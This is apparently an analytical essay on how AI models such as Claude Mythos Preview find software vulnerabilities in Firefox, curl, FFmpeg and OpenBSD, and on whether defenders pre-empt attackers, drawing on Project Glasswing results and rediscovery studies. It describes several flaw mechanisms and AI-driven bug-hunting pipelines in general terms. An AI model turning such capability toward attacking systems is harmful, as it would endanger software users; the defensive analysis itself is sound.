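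3. Many copies of the model start work, each on a different file, beginning with the highest-rated ones. Their instructions amount to a request to find a vulnerability.
4. Each copy reads the code, suggests a possible flaw and runs the program to test the suggestion, repeating this as often as it needs to. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a flaw, with an input that triggers it.
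5. Another copy of the model reads each report and judges whether the flaw is real and important.

Running the program makes the reports much more reliable. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models such as GPT-4 only read the code and raised too many false alarms to be useful at scale. Mozilla's newer system also writes and runs a test for each suspected flaw. If the test causes a memory error that a sanitizer detects, the flaw is almost certainly real. A second model screens the results before security staff work on them, according to Techzine's *Mozilla*. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs it had found with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them were genuine.

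Other kinds of flaw are harder to confirm, because someone has to judge what the program is supposed to allow. In November 2026 Anthropic's free scanning service reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, each with a demonstration. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and decided three were not bugs. The remaining report was wrong, and its suggested patch would have created the vulnerability it described.

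### Why models find flaws that fuzzers miss

*An AI Just Found Thousands of Zero-Days in Everything You Use* (2026) reports that automated tests had run the faulty code in FFmpeg five million times without exposing its 16-year-old flaw. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and reserves one number to mean "no slice". An ordinary frame has only a handful of slices, so the count never gets near that number. In a frame with tens of thousands of slices, a real slice can receive the reserved number, and FFmpeg then writes outside the memory it should use.

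Coverage guidance probably gave the fuzzers little help, because adding slices to a frame stops reaching new code long before the frame has the tens of thousands needed to trigger the flaw. Someone reading the code can spot the problem by noticing that the slice counter has no upper limit, while the table that stores its values can only hold numbers up to a certain size. For years, fuzzers missed a similar flaw in how Firefox handled HTML tables with more than 65,535 rows.

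The OpenBSD flaw was 27 years old and let a stranger crash any machine that answered ordinary internet connections. The crash required a number to be both below one limit and above a higher one, which looks impossible. But OpenBSD's method of comparing such numbers gave wrong answers when they were very far apart, and a missing check earlier in the code allowed them to be that far apart. The flaw existed during almost all the years in which Ozment and Schechter counted OpenBSD's flaws, but their data couldn't include it because nobody had found it yet.

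Models can also use information that a fuzzer ignores. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, notes that models compare code with the programmer's comments, with the rules of internet protocols and with what they know of other software that curl uses. They can also check versions of curl for platforms where its developers can't run their other analysis tools. But all the flaws they had reported in curl by May 2026 were new examples of familiar mistakes.

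### Why repeated searches give different results

A model's output is partly random, so two runs on the same file can check for different flaws. The search that found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

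Suppose a flaw turns up in one run out of a thousand. A thousand runs then have about a 63% chance of finding it, and if two teams each make a thousand runs, there is about a 40% chance that both will find it. Two teams with the same model and budget could therefore end up with different lists of flaws.

Results also vary with the model and the software that directs it. Vlcek reports in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that when the security company AISLE compared different analysis systems on identical code, their lists of flaws barely overlapped. A customer told AISLE that its in-house system had found flaws that every commercial tool missed, and that the commercial tools had found flaws the in-house system missed. AISLE sells such a tool, so it has a commercial interest in these claims, but the HoF-Bench results also favoured mixing models over rerunning the best one.

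### From 22 flaws in Firefox to 271

In early 2026 Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages, and then worked with Mozilla to search the rest of the browser. Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* reports 22 vulnerabilities and 90 other bugs. Of all these finds, 14 were high-severity bugs, and some were kinds of logic error that fuzzers had not found before. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reports that the same model had already found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source libraries.

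Mozilla then used an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw, not that anyone has a working attack. Firefox runs web pages in a sandbox, a process with few permissions, so an attacker generally has to combine several flaws to take over a computer.

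The twelvefold increase overstates how much better the new model was, because Mozilla had built a larger search system in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, giving each model one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. The newer model, Mythos Preview, caused 595 crashes in the two mildest categories, a little more than twice the roughly 250 to 275 that Opus 4.6 caused. Mythos Preview also gained full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did.

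Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Outside researchers reported 41 of them, and Mozilla found the 271 and another 111. Fuzzing and other older methods found about a third of those 111, so AI models in Mozilla's own system found roughly 345 of the 423, or four-fifths.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 to let defenders search important software with Mythos Preview before models of similar ability became widely available. It kept the model from the public and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) reports that the partners mainly search their own systems and that Anthropic backed the project with $100 million in usage credits. In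 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. The new group includes suppliers of power, water and health care, sectors the first group had hardly covered (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The first progress report, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), appeared on 22 May. The partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in a month. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

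Anthropic itself also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Six outside security firms checked most of the reports that people had reviewed by then.

| Result of the open-source scan by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 |
| Suspected vulnerabilities that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| High or critical reports that people had checked | 1,752 |
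| Checked reports that described a real vulnerability | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Checked reports that people also rated high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |

Anthropic expects the 6,202 reports to yield nearly 3,900 real vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, assuming that the unchecked reports are as accurate as the checked ones. The 90.6% rate can't be applied to the other 16,817 suspected vulnerabilities, which the model rated less severe, and accuracy may be much worse among them. The maintainers of curl accepted only 11% of the 45 claims from the November scan, 44 of which the service had rated low severity.

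The model's severity ratings also look less accurate in the larger sample. In April, reviewers agreed exactly with 89% of its ratings in 198 reports. By May, they had confirmed a high or critical rating for only 69% of the vulnerabilities they found to be real.

Schneier argues in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic released too little detail for outsiders to check its claims, and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic says it withheld details because most of the flaws were still unpatched, with fixes for only 75 of the 530 serious ones it had reported. The comparison on OSS-Fuzz projects included only Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show whether Mythos is better than other companies' models. The Firefox results are easier to trust, since Mozilla confirmed and fixed the flaws itself and published a sample of the reports.

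### What later searches found in the same programs

If flaws are running out, later searches should find fewer of them. Firefox has the most data, but Mozilla has changed how it lists bugs. It used to group memory errors found by its own staff under a few CVE identifiers. Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 153* (2026), from July, has 63 entries, three of which cover an unstated number of bugs. Mozilla explains in *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) that every bug had its own entry by October. The autumn totals are therefore roughly comparable with April's count of individual bugs, but not with July's count of entries.

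The figures for the last three releases come from Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi*, Mynavi News' *「Firefox 160」を試す* (2026) and IBTimes Australia's *Mozilla Releases Firefox 161 With Per-Site VPN Rules, One-Click Fire Button*.

| Firefox releases | Date in 2026 | Security flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| All April releases | April | 423 |
| Firefox 159 | 27 October | 167 |
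| Firefox 160 | 10 November | more than 100 |
| Firefox 161 | 24 November | 110 |

Firefox 160 and 161 together fixed at least 210 flaws in November. That is about half of April's total, but still seven to ten times as many as in a typical month in 2025. The drop is consistent with fewer flaws remaining, but it could have other causes. The number of fixes also depends partly on how fast programmers work, and Mozilla hasn't published how much searching it did each month. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, confirm only that Mozilla still uses leading AI models to find and fix flaws.

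OpenAI reported 41 of the 167 flaws in Firefox 159, all of high severity, including 34 credited to Codex Security, its AI agent for finding vulnerabilities. Six months after Mozilla's large search with Mythos Preview, OpenAI had found dozens of serious flaws still in the browser, though some may have been in recent code. Mozilla's advisories list the component, reporter and severity of each flaw, but not when programmers introduced it.

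By May, other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over eight to ten months, probably including fixes for a dozen or more vulnerabilities. A Mythos Preview scan of curl's 178,000 lines of code then reported five vulnerabilities, but the maintainers confirmed only one, of low severity. Stenberg observed that new flaws were slowly becoming harder to find.

Curl had published 188 vulnerabilities in its history up to May, and by November its maintainers had confirmed 81 in 2026 alone. Writing curl in a memory-safe language, which prevents most memory errors automatically, would probably have avoided only 14 of those. AISLE's engineers have found 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group ever has.

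In September Anthropic's scanning service found one of curl's worst flaws in a long time. Under unusual conditions, a malicious server could run its own code on a computer uploading a file to it. The flaw was a memory error in the code for HTTP/2, a newer version of the web protocol. The May scan had covered HTTP/2 and found no memory errors anywhere in curl, so either it missed this one or programmers introduced it afterwards.

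All five vulnerabilities from the November scan were of low severity, which may mean that serious flaws in curl are becoming rare. But the maintainers had also begun to reject some minor problems that they would previously have accepted as vulnerabilities. Stenberg explains that AI tools try combinations of curl's options that real users are unlikely to choose, and that the number of possible combinations is almost infinite. The number of vulnerabilities counted therefore depends partly on how unlikely a problem must be before the maintainers reject it.

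More vulnerabilities also turned up in FFmpeg and Wireshark. The research posts listed with Vlcek's essay report 21 security issues that AISLE found in FFmpeg, announced on 5 August 2026, and six high or critical vulnerabilities announced on 27 August. One of those had been in the code for 19 years, longer than the flaw that made news in April. In September AISLE announced 16 vulnerabilities in Wireshark, where adding machines had stopped helping Böhme and Falk's fuzzers.

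### Mozilla's argument that flaws are finite

In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla takes a hopeful view, arguing that people build browsers in modules so that they can reason about whether each part is correct, which limits how complex the flaws can be. Mozilla had seen no category or complexity of flaw that human researchers could find and Mythos Preview couldn't. The model also hadn't found any flaw that an elite researcher couldn't have found.

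This matters because attackers used to benefit from flaws that people could find but machines could not. They could spend months of expert work on one flaw that fuzzers had missed, while defenders had to worry about all such flaws. If machines can find them all cheaply, attackers lose that advantage, and defenders can work through the existing flaws until none are left.

The argument depends on people being able to understand the code, which Mozilla concedes may change as AI writes more of it. If nobody can follow the code, its flaws might depend on interactions that no researcher could work out, so a model that matched the best researchers could still miss many of them. Mozilla says it is essential to keep code understandable to humans, especially in browsers and operating systems.

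Even for code that people understand, the evidence doesn't show that models can find every flaw. A tool may be able to find flaws in every category and still miss individual cases. Fuzzers were good at finding memory errors, but one in FFmpeg lasted 16 years. Any flaws that neither people nor the model can find would also be missing from Mozilla's records, however many there were. In May Mozilla acknowledged that it hadn't found all of Firefox's hidden flaws and was still concentrating on selected files and functions.

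Mozilla's case is stronger for types of flaw that a design change can remove. Researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox several times by altering certain shared objects, until Mozilla made those objects unchangeable by default. According to Mozilla's logs, the AI models tried the same route many times and failed. The May report on curl credited the program's good result partly to the standard functions it uses throughout to limit the size of data.

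### Why better tools and new code may keep the finds coming

Vlcek agrees that flaws are finite but thinks defenders are far from finding them all. In this view, each better tool makes some hidden flaws easy to find and "exposes a new tail" of harder ones. For example, years of fuzzing did not find all the flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

The essay's main evidence is the price of exploits. Brokers' highest offer rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019, and is now between $7 million and $9 million. Vlcek argues that prices would have fallen if discovery had become cheap. But prices would also rise if flaws were running out. Stronger sandboxes can also raise prices by forcing attackers to combine more flaws. The prices show that the best exploits are hard to get, but they don't show how many flaws are left.

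AISLE also profits from the belief that ordinary AI scans aren't enough. Its vulnerability reports are better evidence than the essay, because the maintainers of curl checked them and published 35 of them.

New code is a separate reason to expect more vulnerabilities to be found. Curl's developers make about 11 changes a day, and they have written or rewritten each line about four times on average. A change can also make an old mistake dangerous. The mistake behind FFmpeg's 16-year-old flaw dates from 2003, but it became a vulnerability only when programmers reorganised the code in 2010.

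To see how new code affects the count, suppose a program starts with 1,000 flaws. Each year a search finds half of the flaws present, and programmers then add 100 more. The search finds 500, 300, 200, 150 and 125 flaws in the first five years. The yearly count keeps falling towards 100 but never goes below it, so the search can seem to have stopped making progress even when nearly all the old flaws are gone. Mozilla plans to scan each change as programmers add it, which would lower the number of new flaws that reach users.

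### What future counts would show

A falling or steady total is therefore not enough to show whether old flaws are running out. Four other measurements would help.

| Measurement | If old flaws are running out | If better tools keep exposing old flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws that each new model finds in unchanged code | Fewer each time | As many as before, or more |
| Age of the flaws found | Mostly recent | Often ten years or more |
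| Severity of old flaws found | Increasingly low | Still often high |
| Overlap between independent searches | Growing | Small |

The results so far are mixed. The 19-year-old flaw in FFmpeg supports Vlcek's view, and the 41 serious flaws OpenAI found in Firefox probably do too, unless most were in new code. The November scan of curl gives some support to Mozilla's view. Growing overlap between different models' findings would be the weakest sign of success, because models that miss the same flaws would also have overlapping findings.

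The cleanest test would be to give every new model the same budget to search the same old version of Firefox, so that new code couldn't add flaws. Later models may have learned about flaws Mozilla has already published, so only previously unknown flaws should count. If several much stronger models in a row found almost none, that would be good evidence that few findable flaws remained in that version.

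## Whether defenders find the flaws that attackers find

A defender can fix thousands of flaws and still miss the one an attacker uses. The number of flaws AI models have found is therefore a poor measure of how many attacks defenders have prevented. The number of attacks prevented depends on pre-emption, which means finding and fixing flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. Before AI tools, defenders each year found only a small share of the flaws a skilled attacker knew about. It is too early to tell whether AI has changed this.

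### One attacker against ten million hours of testing

The security engineer Ross Anderson described the problem in a 2001 paper, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *Why Information Security is Hard* quotes. In his example, Paddy wants to break into the British Army's computers, and Brian has to stop him. The software has a million bugs, and finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. Paddy has a day job and tests for 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of experts and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

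If finding a bug takes M hours on average, the chance of finding it within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/M)

| | Paddy | Brian |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of testing in a year | 1,000 | 10 million |
| Chance of finding a particular bug | 1 in a million | 1% |
| Expected number of bugs found | 1 | 9,950 |

Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 bugs and has a 10% chance of finding Paddy's. Both figures are about ten times too high for these inputs. They would be roughly right if Brian had 100 million hours. The error makes Anderson's argument look weaker than it is, because Brian has only a 1% chance of having found Paddy's bug even though he tests 10,000 times as much. Anderson also expects Brian to find the bug within ten years, but Brian's chance by then is still under 10%. He would need about 230 years to reach 90%.

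Anderson considers three things that could help Brian, the defender. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security, but Paddy, the attacker, would then need only about 100 helpers, and together they would still do far less work than Brian. A single change can sometimes remove many flaws, as when a new compiler prevents a common memory error. Designers can also make the security-critical part of a system small enough that they can find all its bugs. Anderson thought this was unlikely to happen soon because it would make applications harder to develop, but the seL4 team later did something close to it by proof.

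The result depends heavily on assuming that there are a million bugs, all very hard to find. Suppose there were only 100, each taking 100,000 hours to find on average. Paddy would still find about one a year, but Brian would find nearly all of them within a month. An attacker's rate of success therefore doesn't show whether defenders can catch up. That depends much more on whether the attacker's flaws come from a small stock of easy ones or a vast stock of hard ones, and real software has both.

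### High coverage and a faster search

Suppose defenders find 90% of flaws, a far higher share than Brian, and an attacker holds five flaws that are as hard for defenders to find as any others. The chance that defenders have found all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The table shows the same calculation for other cases.

| Flaw coverage | Attacker holds 1 flaw | Attacker holds 5 | Attacker holds 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
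| 90% | 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% |

Defenders have an advantage when an attack needs several flaws at once, as attacks on Firefox generally do. If an attack needs three particular flaws and defenders have an independent 90% chance of finding each, they miss all three only once in a thousand cases. However, an attacker with a large stockpile can replace flaws that defenders find, which weakens this protection.

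Defenders also need to find each flaw before attackers do. Suppose both sides search for the same 10,000 flaws until all have been found, and defenders are ten times as fast at finding each one. Attackers would have a 1 in 11 chance of finding any given flaw first, so they would find about 900 before defenders do, even if some flaws are much harder to find than others. Attackers would probably use only a few of the 900, since most known flaws show no evidence of exploitation.

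Defenders would have to search a hundred times as fast as attackers to cut the number of flaws that attackers find first to about 100. They could do slightly better by finding 90% of the flaws before attackers started searching. If attackers then searched at a tenth of the defenders' speed, they would find only about 90 flaws first.

### What makes two searches overlap

Two searches usually overlap more than these calculations assume, because both sides tend to find the easy flaws. In the earlier example of 100 easy and 100 hard flaws, defenders who find 80% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones have a flaw coverage of only 45%. But if attackers search equally well, the defenders have found 65 of the attackers' 90 flaws, or 72%. This overlap helps defenders, although it also makes capture-recapture estimates too optimistic.

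Defenders find fewer of the flaws an attacker finds when the attacker's search is specialised. If another attacker ignores the easy flaws and finds ten hard ones, the same defenders will have found only about one of the ten.

People also specialise without meaning to. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, observes that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it at length, yet a second tester can quickly find several bugs. Volunteers mostly want to fix failures that irritate them, so they are unlikely to study Linux's smartcard drivers as closely as an enemy government might. Anderson also gives the counterargument that if flaws are spread randomly through the code, no part should be more promising to attackers than another. This is true only if defenders have searched every part equally well.

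Attackers and defenders may not search the same software. In a column for USENIX (2017), Geer and the cryptographer Jon Callas suspect that more than half of the code each country depends on is unique to that country. Defenders who search only the world's most popular programs would miss flaws in the rest.

Geer and Callas also consider whether attackers rely on the same flaws. If many do, fixing a shared flaw stops all of them from using it, and one more secret stockpile adds little danger. Defenders have to find each attacker's flaws separately if there is no overlap.

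### Why more searching can help attackers first

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, ask what happens as both sides put more effort into finding flaws. Their model gives the expected number of zero-days that attackers obtain:

expected zero-days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

N is the total number of flaws. A and D are the attackers' and defenders' efforts, measured so that one unit finds one flaw on average. The expression before the multiplication sign is the number of flaws that attackers find, and the fraction after it is the share that defenders have missed.

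The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that programmers add no new flaws during the search. It also assumes that each unit of effort yields the same number of flaws until none are left.

With ten flaws and equal effort, attackers end up with 0.9 zero-days on average if each side finds one flaw, and 2.5 if each finds five. The average falls to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if each finds all ten. A little searching by both sides helps attackers because the two seldom find the same flaw. Once defenders have found more than half of the flaws, more effort by both sides leaves attackers with fewer zero-days. If defenders put in ten times as much effort as attackers, the turning point is still 50%, but attackers get far fewer zero-days at every level of effort.

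Anderson's example follows a similar pattern. The table shows what would happen in one year if better tools sped up Paddy and Brian by the same factor.

| How much faster both become | Bugs Paddy finds | Share of all bugs Brian finds | Paddy's bugs that Brian has missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 10 times | 10 | 10% | 9 |
| 100 times | 100 | 63% | 37 |
| 500 times | 500 | 99.3% | 3 |
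| 1,000 times | 1,000 | 99.995% | 0.05 |

Tools 100 times faster would make Brian's position much worse, but tools 1,000 times faster would almost solve his problem. So evidence that AI helps attackers now doesn't rule out AI helping defenders later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern still holds when they relax their assumptions to allow for diminishing returns or related discoveries. Diminishing returns could still delay the turning point for a long time. Under Böhme and Falk's laws, for example, a fixed fuzzing method needs many times more machines for each equal increase in the number of flaws it finds.

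New code is a bigger obstacle. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they find most flaws, and find them faster than programmers add new ones. The model's other assumptions also favor defenders. It treats everyone who wants flaws fixed as a single defender with shared results, and it treats a flaw as harmless once both sides have found it, even if attackers found it a year earlier or nobody has installed the fix.

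### How often people have found the same flaw

Rediscovery means that two parties find the same flaw independently. Two studies from 2017 measured how often it happens and reached quite different figures.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) of the RAND Corporation used records from a private group that develops exploits, covering more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. They checked which of the underlying flaws other people had since found and made public. After a year, others had found and made public about 5.7% of the flaws in a given stockpile. CyberScoop reports figures of 0.87% after 90 days and 40% over the full 14 years.

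The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before their flaws became public. A quarter lasted about a year and a half or less, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic, including whether the source code was open, that reliably predicted how long an exploit would last.

The figure of 5.7% looks low beside these lifetimes. If flaws become public at a constant rate and last 6.9 years on average, the share that becomes public in a year should be

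1 − e^(−1/6.9) ≈ 13.5%

The lifetime estimate is based on tracking 127 of the exploits from the date of their discovery, while the 5.7% figure comes from checking a stockpile once a year and discarding the exploits that have become public. The chance that a flaw becomes public within a year of its discovery may therefore be well above 5.7%.

Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the dataset is small and may be unusual. It also notes that critics of government stockpiles are asking a somewhat different question from how often flaws become public. If a foreign spy agency had found one of the flaws and kept it secret, the researchers couldn't have known. This matters less for pre-emption, because the group's exploits resemble what a capable attacker might hold, and defenders usually deprive attackers of such exploits through public disclosure. On either estimate, defenders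 before AI left most of such a stockpile intact each year.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied flaws reported to software makers. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if a second party also reported it, usually before a fix was public. Nearly all the flaws were of high or critical severity, though the OpenSSL data also included medium ones.

| Software | Years | Flaws | Found by more than one party |
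|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 (10.8%) |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 (21.9%) |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 (14.0%) |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 (3.5%) |
| Total | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 (12.7%) |

An earlier version of the study gave higher figures, which The Hill reported as 15% to 20% in *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*. Herr and colleagues then found that some of the Chrome duplicates were repeat reports by the same person or by Google's automated fuzzer, and removed them.

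The corrected figures probably still understate rediscovery. Once a fix is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, and attackers don't report theirs. Records are also incomplete. In 2014 Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other. OpenSSL credited only Google's researcher, so the study doesn't count Heartbleed as rediscovered. But some of the rediscoveries it does count may not have been independent, because news of one flaw encourages other researchers to look in the same place.

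The most severe flaws appear less likely to be found by more than one person. Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, told the researchers that 16.9% of the most severe flaws reported to it had duplicate reports, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two severity categories. If the flaws attackers find follow the same pattern, defenders are less likely to find the ones that could do the most harm.

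### Why the two studies disagree

The studies measured different kinds of overlap. Ablon and Bogart asked how often the public found flaws that a skilled group was keeping secret, while Herr and colleagues asked how often two people, whatever their skills, reported the same flaw to its maker.

The two studies also covered different kinds of flaws. The private group had turned its flaws into working exploits, and about 60% of them affected closed-source software, mainly Microsoft's. The other study's flaws were all in open-source programs, and many would have been hard to use in an attack. Flaws that people report to software makers are probably easier to find, on average, than flaws a professional group chooses to keep.

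Herr and colleagues accept that these differences explain much of the gap, but still reject the finding that under 1% of flaws become public within 90 days. In their data, 9.5% of Chrome flaws and 20.2% of Android flaws were reported again within three months. Neither result applies to all attackers. A criminal who looks for simple flaws in a popular phone may hold many that defenders will soon find, while an intelligence agency may hold few.

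Low overlap also has more than one explanation. Ablon and Bogart suggest that flaws are either very numerous or very hard to find. Geer and Callas's USENIX column adds that flaws might be fairly rare in any amount of code, but that the total is growing too fast for researchers to search it all. More searching would help in every case, but defenders have a much better chance of finding all the flaws in a program whose code rarely changes.

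### Whether AI tools find the same flaws

AI could lead defenders and attackers to find more of the same flaws if both sides use similar tools. Ablon and Bogart note that researchers who use the same techniques may find the same flaws, even deeply buried ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise suggest that highly optimised tools might find the same flaws more often than people do, which would help defenders.

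The repeated scans of Pillow are consistent with this, since two scans shared about 76% of their suspected flaws on average. That is far above the rates in the 2017 studies, but some of the suspected flaws may not be real, and an attacker is unlikely to copy a defender's settings exactly. In AISLE's comparison, the findings of different systems barely overlapped. Attackers may therefore find many of the same flaws as defenders if they use the same model and methods, but different ones if they use another system.

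Attackers can also run a widely available scanner on a program, assume that defenders will soon fix whatever it reports, and concentrate on flaws that it misses.

Mosk provides indirect evidence from 7,237 outside researchers who had found flaws in 2024. After Project Glasswing began, researchers who had worked only on the participating firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code, relative to researchers who had never worked on it. They reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other firms outside China.

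The firms' AI may have been finding the flaws these researchers would otherwise have found. But the researchers may also have moved because they expected more competition, and part of the fall may continue a trend from 2025. The firms still had flaws for outsiders to find, since total reports from outsiders roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had no credited finds in 2024.

Attackers might do as these researchers did and move to code that defenders search less. If so, defenders with the best AI would become safer partly because attacks would shift to everyone else.

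### What changed at firms with early access

The best evidence on pre-emption so far also comes from Mosk's study, which compares 13 firms in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms from October 2025 to September 2026. The Glasswing firms are the 12 launch partners and IBM, which joined in May. The Chinese firms range from Huawei and Lenovo to small router makers. They are a useful comparison because Anthropic's terms bar them from using its models, so none could join later. They did have Chinese AI models, so the study measures the benefit of having a stronger model rather than of having AI at all.

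The Glasswing firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed relative to the Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. The number of disclosed flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as Larkfile's missing permission check, also roughly doubled. The Glasswing firms' own security teams found about 4 of the published flaws per firm each month before access and 32 afterwards. Most of the increase seems to come from new discoveries, because the number of flaws that had waited more than 90 days for publication did not change.

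The size of the increase is less certain than its direction. Mosk also compared the Glasswing firms with 26 large firms outside China, including Oracle and Intel, and found that disclosures rose by only about 40%. This comparison ran until May 2026, after which some of the 26 firms may have received access. Chinese firms had also lacked access to Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and allowing for that reduces the increase linked to Mythos Preview from about 120% to about 63%.

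The table shows what happened to attacks. A zero-day here is a flaw that attackers were already using when it was disclosed.

| Measure for the Glasswing firms | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws exploited within a month of disclosure | Chinese firms | Fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4% |
| Share of flaws that were zero-days | Chinese firms | Fell by about 70%, from 1.2% |
| Share of flaws exploited within three months | Large firms outside China | Fell by about two-thirds, from 1.9% |
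| Number of flaws exploited within three months | Large firms outside China | No clear change, about 6.5 a month |
| Number of zero-days | Large firms outside China | No clear change, about four a month |

Mosk calls the fall in the shares suggestive, because the study has only 13 treated firms and some of the results depend on the comparison group and the period. The comparison with Chinese firms rests on very few cases, because only eight of their flaws had evidence of exploitation within three months, compared with 59 at the Glasswing firms.

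### Why a smaller share does not mean fewer attacks

The share of disclosed flaws that attackers use can fall simply because defenders disclose more. Suppose a group of firms discloses 400 flaws a month and attackers are already using four of them. If the firms buy a better scanner and disclose 800 a month, and attackers are still using four, the share falls from 1% to 0.5%.

| | Flaws disclosed | Zero-days | Share |
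|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scanner | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| After, with dilution only | 800 | 4 | 0.5% |
| After, with some pre-emption | 800 | 2 | 0.25% |

With dilution, attackers weren't using any of the additional flaws. The share halves, but customers face as many zero-day attacks as before. Pre-emption would reduce the number of zero-days, but Mosk finds no clear sign of that yet.

Some dilution is almost inevitable because people find the two kinds of flaw in different ways. They find many zero-days by detecting an attack, while a code scan mostly adds flaws that nobody has seen in use. Mosk adjusts for the type and severity of each flaw, but this doesn't remove the effect, because people can find flaws of the same type and severity in different ways.

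The additional flaws could still have been dangerous. A standard system for predicting exploitation rated them about as likely to be used in attacks as earlier flaws. The number of Glasswing flaws with public exploit code also rose by about two-thirds relative to the large firms outside China. The extra disclosures didn't lead to a matching rise in attacks, possibly because attackers have limited time and choose only the most profitable flaws.

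Mosk's abstract concludes that AI helped defenders find and fix more flaws "before attackers exploited them". This is true of the additional flaws, but the detailed analysis makes the narrower claim that defenders removed hidden flaws that attackers weren't using. Removing them pre-empted attacks only if attackers would otherwise have found and used some of them later.

### Why an effect could still appear

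Attackers had developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September 2026 before Project Glasswing began, so Mosk expects a delay before any pre-emption appears. The flaws that defenders fixed in 2026 might otherwise have become attackers' zero-days in 2027 or 2028.

Stockpiled exploits could lengthen the delay. An attacker who loses one exploit to a patch can use another, so the number of attacks may stay the same while the stockpile shrinks. The private group's exploits lasted 6.9 years on average, which suggests that an attacker with a large stockpile could continue for years without finding anything new. Better AI scans might shorten those lifetimes, but the change would take time to appear in monthly attack counts.

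The counts are also too small to show even a large effect quickly. The comparison with the large firms outside China covers only two months after the launch, April and May 2026. At four zero-days a month, about eight would be normal for that period. Chance alone would produce four or fewer about one time in ten, so even a drop by half would not have been convincing evidence of an effect.

Mosk's central estimate is a 29% fall in the number of zero-days. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 73% to a rise of about 84%, so the result is compatible with defenders having pre-empted many zero-days or none, or with the problem having got worse. The data also include only attacks that somebody detected and reported, and the Glasswing firms' own staff detected some of them. Results based only on CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, which depends less on any one firm's reports,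 show the same pattern.

A leaked stockpile would allow a more direct test, because researchers could check how many of its flaws defenders had already fixed. In 2016 and 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency. Herr and colleagues report that only one of five serious flaws in the leak had already been discovered and patched. Five flaws are too few to give a reliable rate, and nobody outside the agency knows how typical they were. But if AI scans had already led to fixes for most of the flaws in a similar leak, that would be much stronger evidence of pre-emption than any rise in the number of flaws that defenders disclose.

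## Fixing found flaws and limiting the harm of the rest

Finding a flaw first only gives defenders a chance to fix it before an attack. By November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects, which had fixed about one in eight. Users often take longer to install a fix than programmers take to write it, and some machines never get one. Defenders therefore also need protection against flaws they haven't fixed or even found.

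### From a suspected flaw to an installed fix

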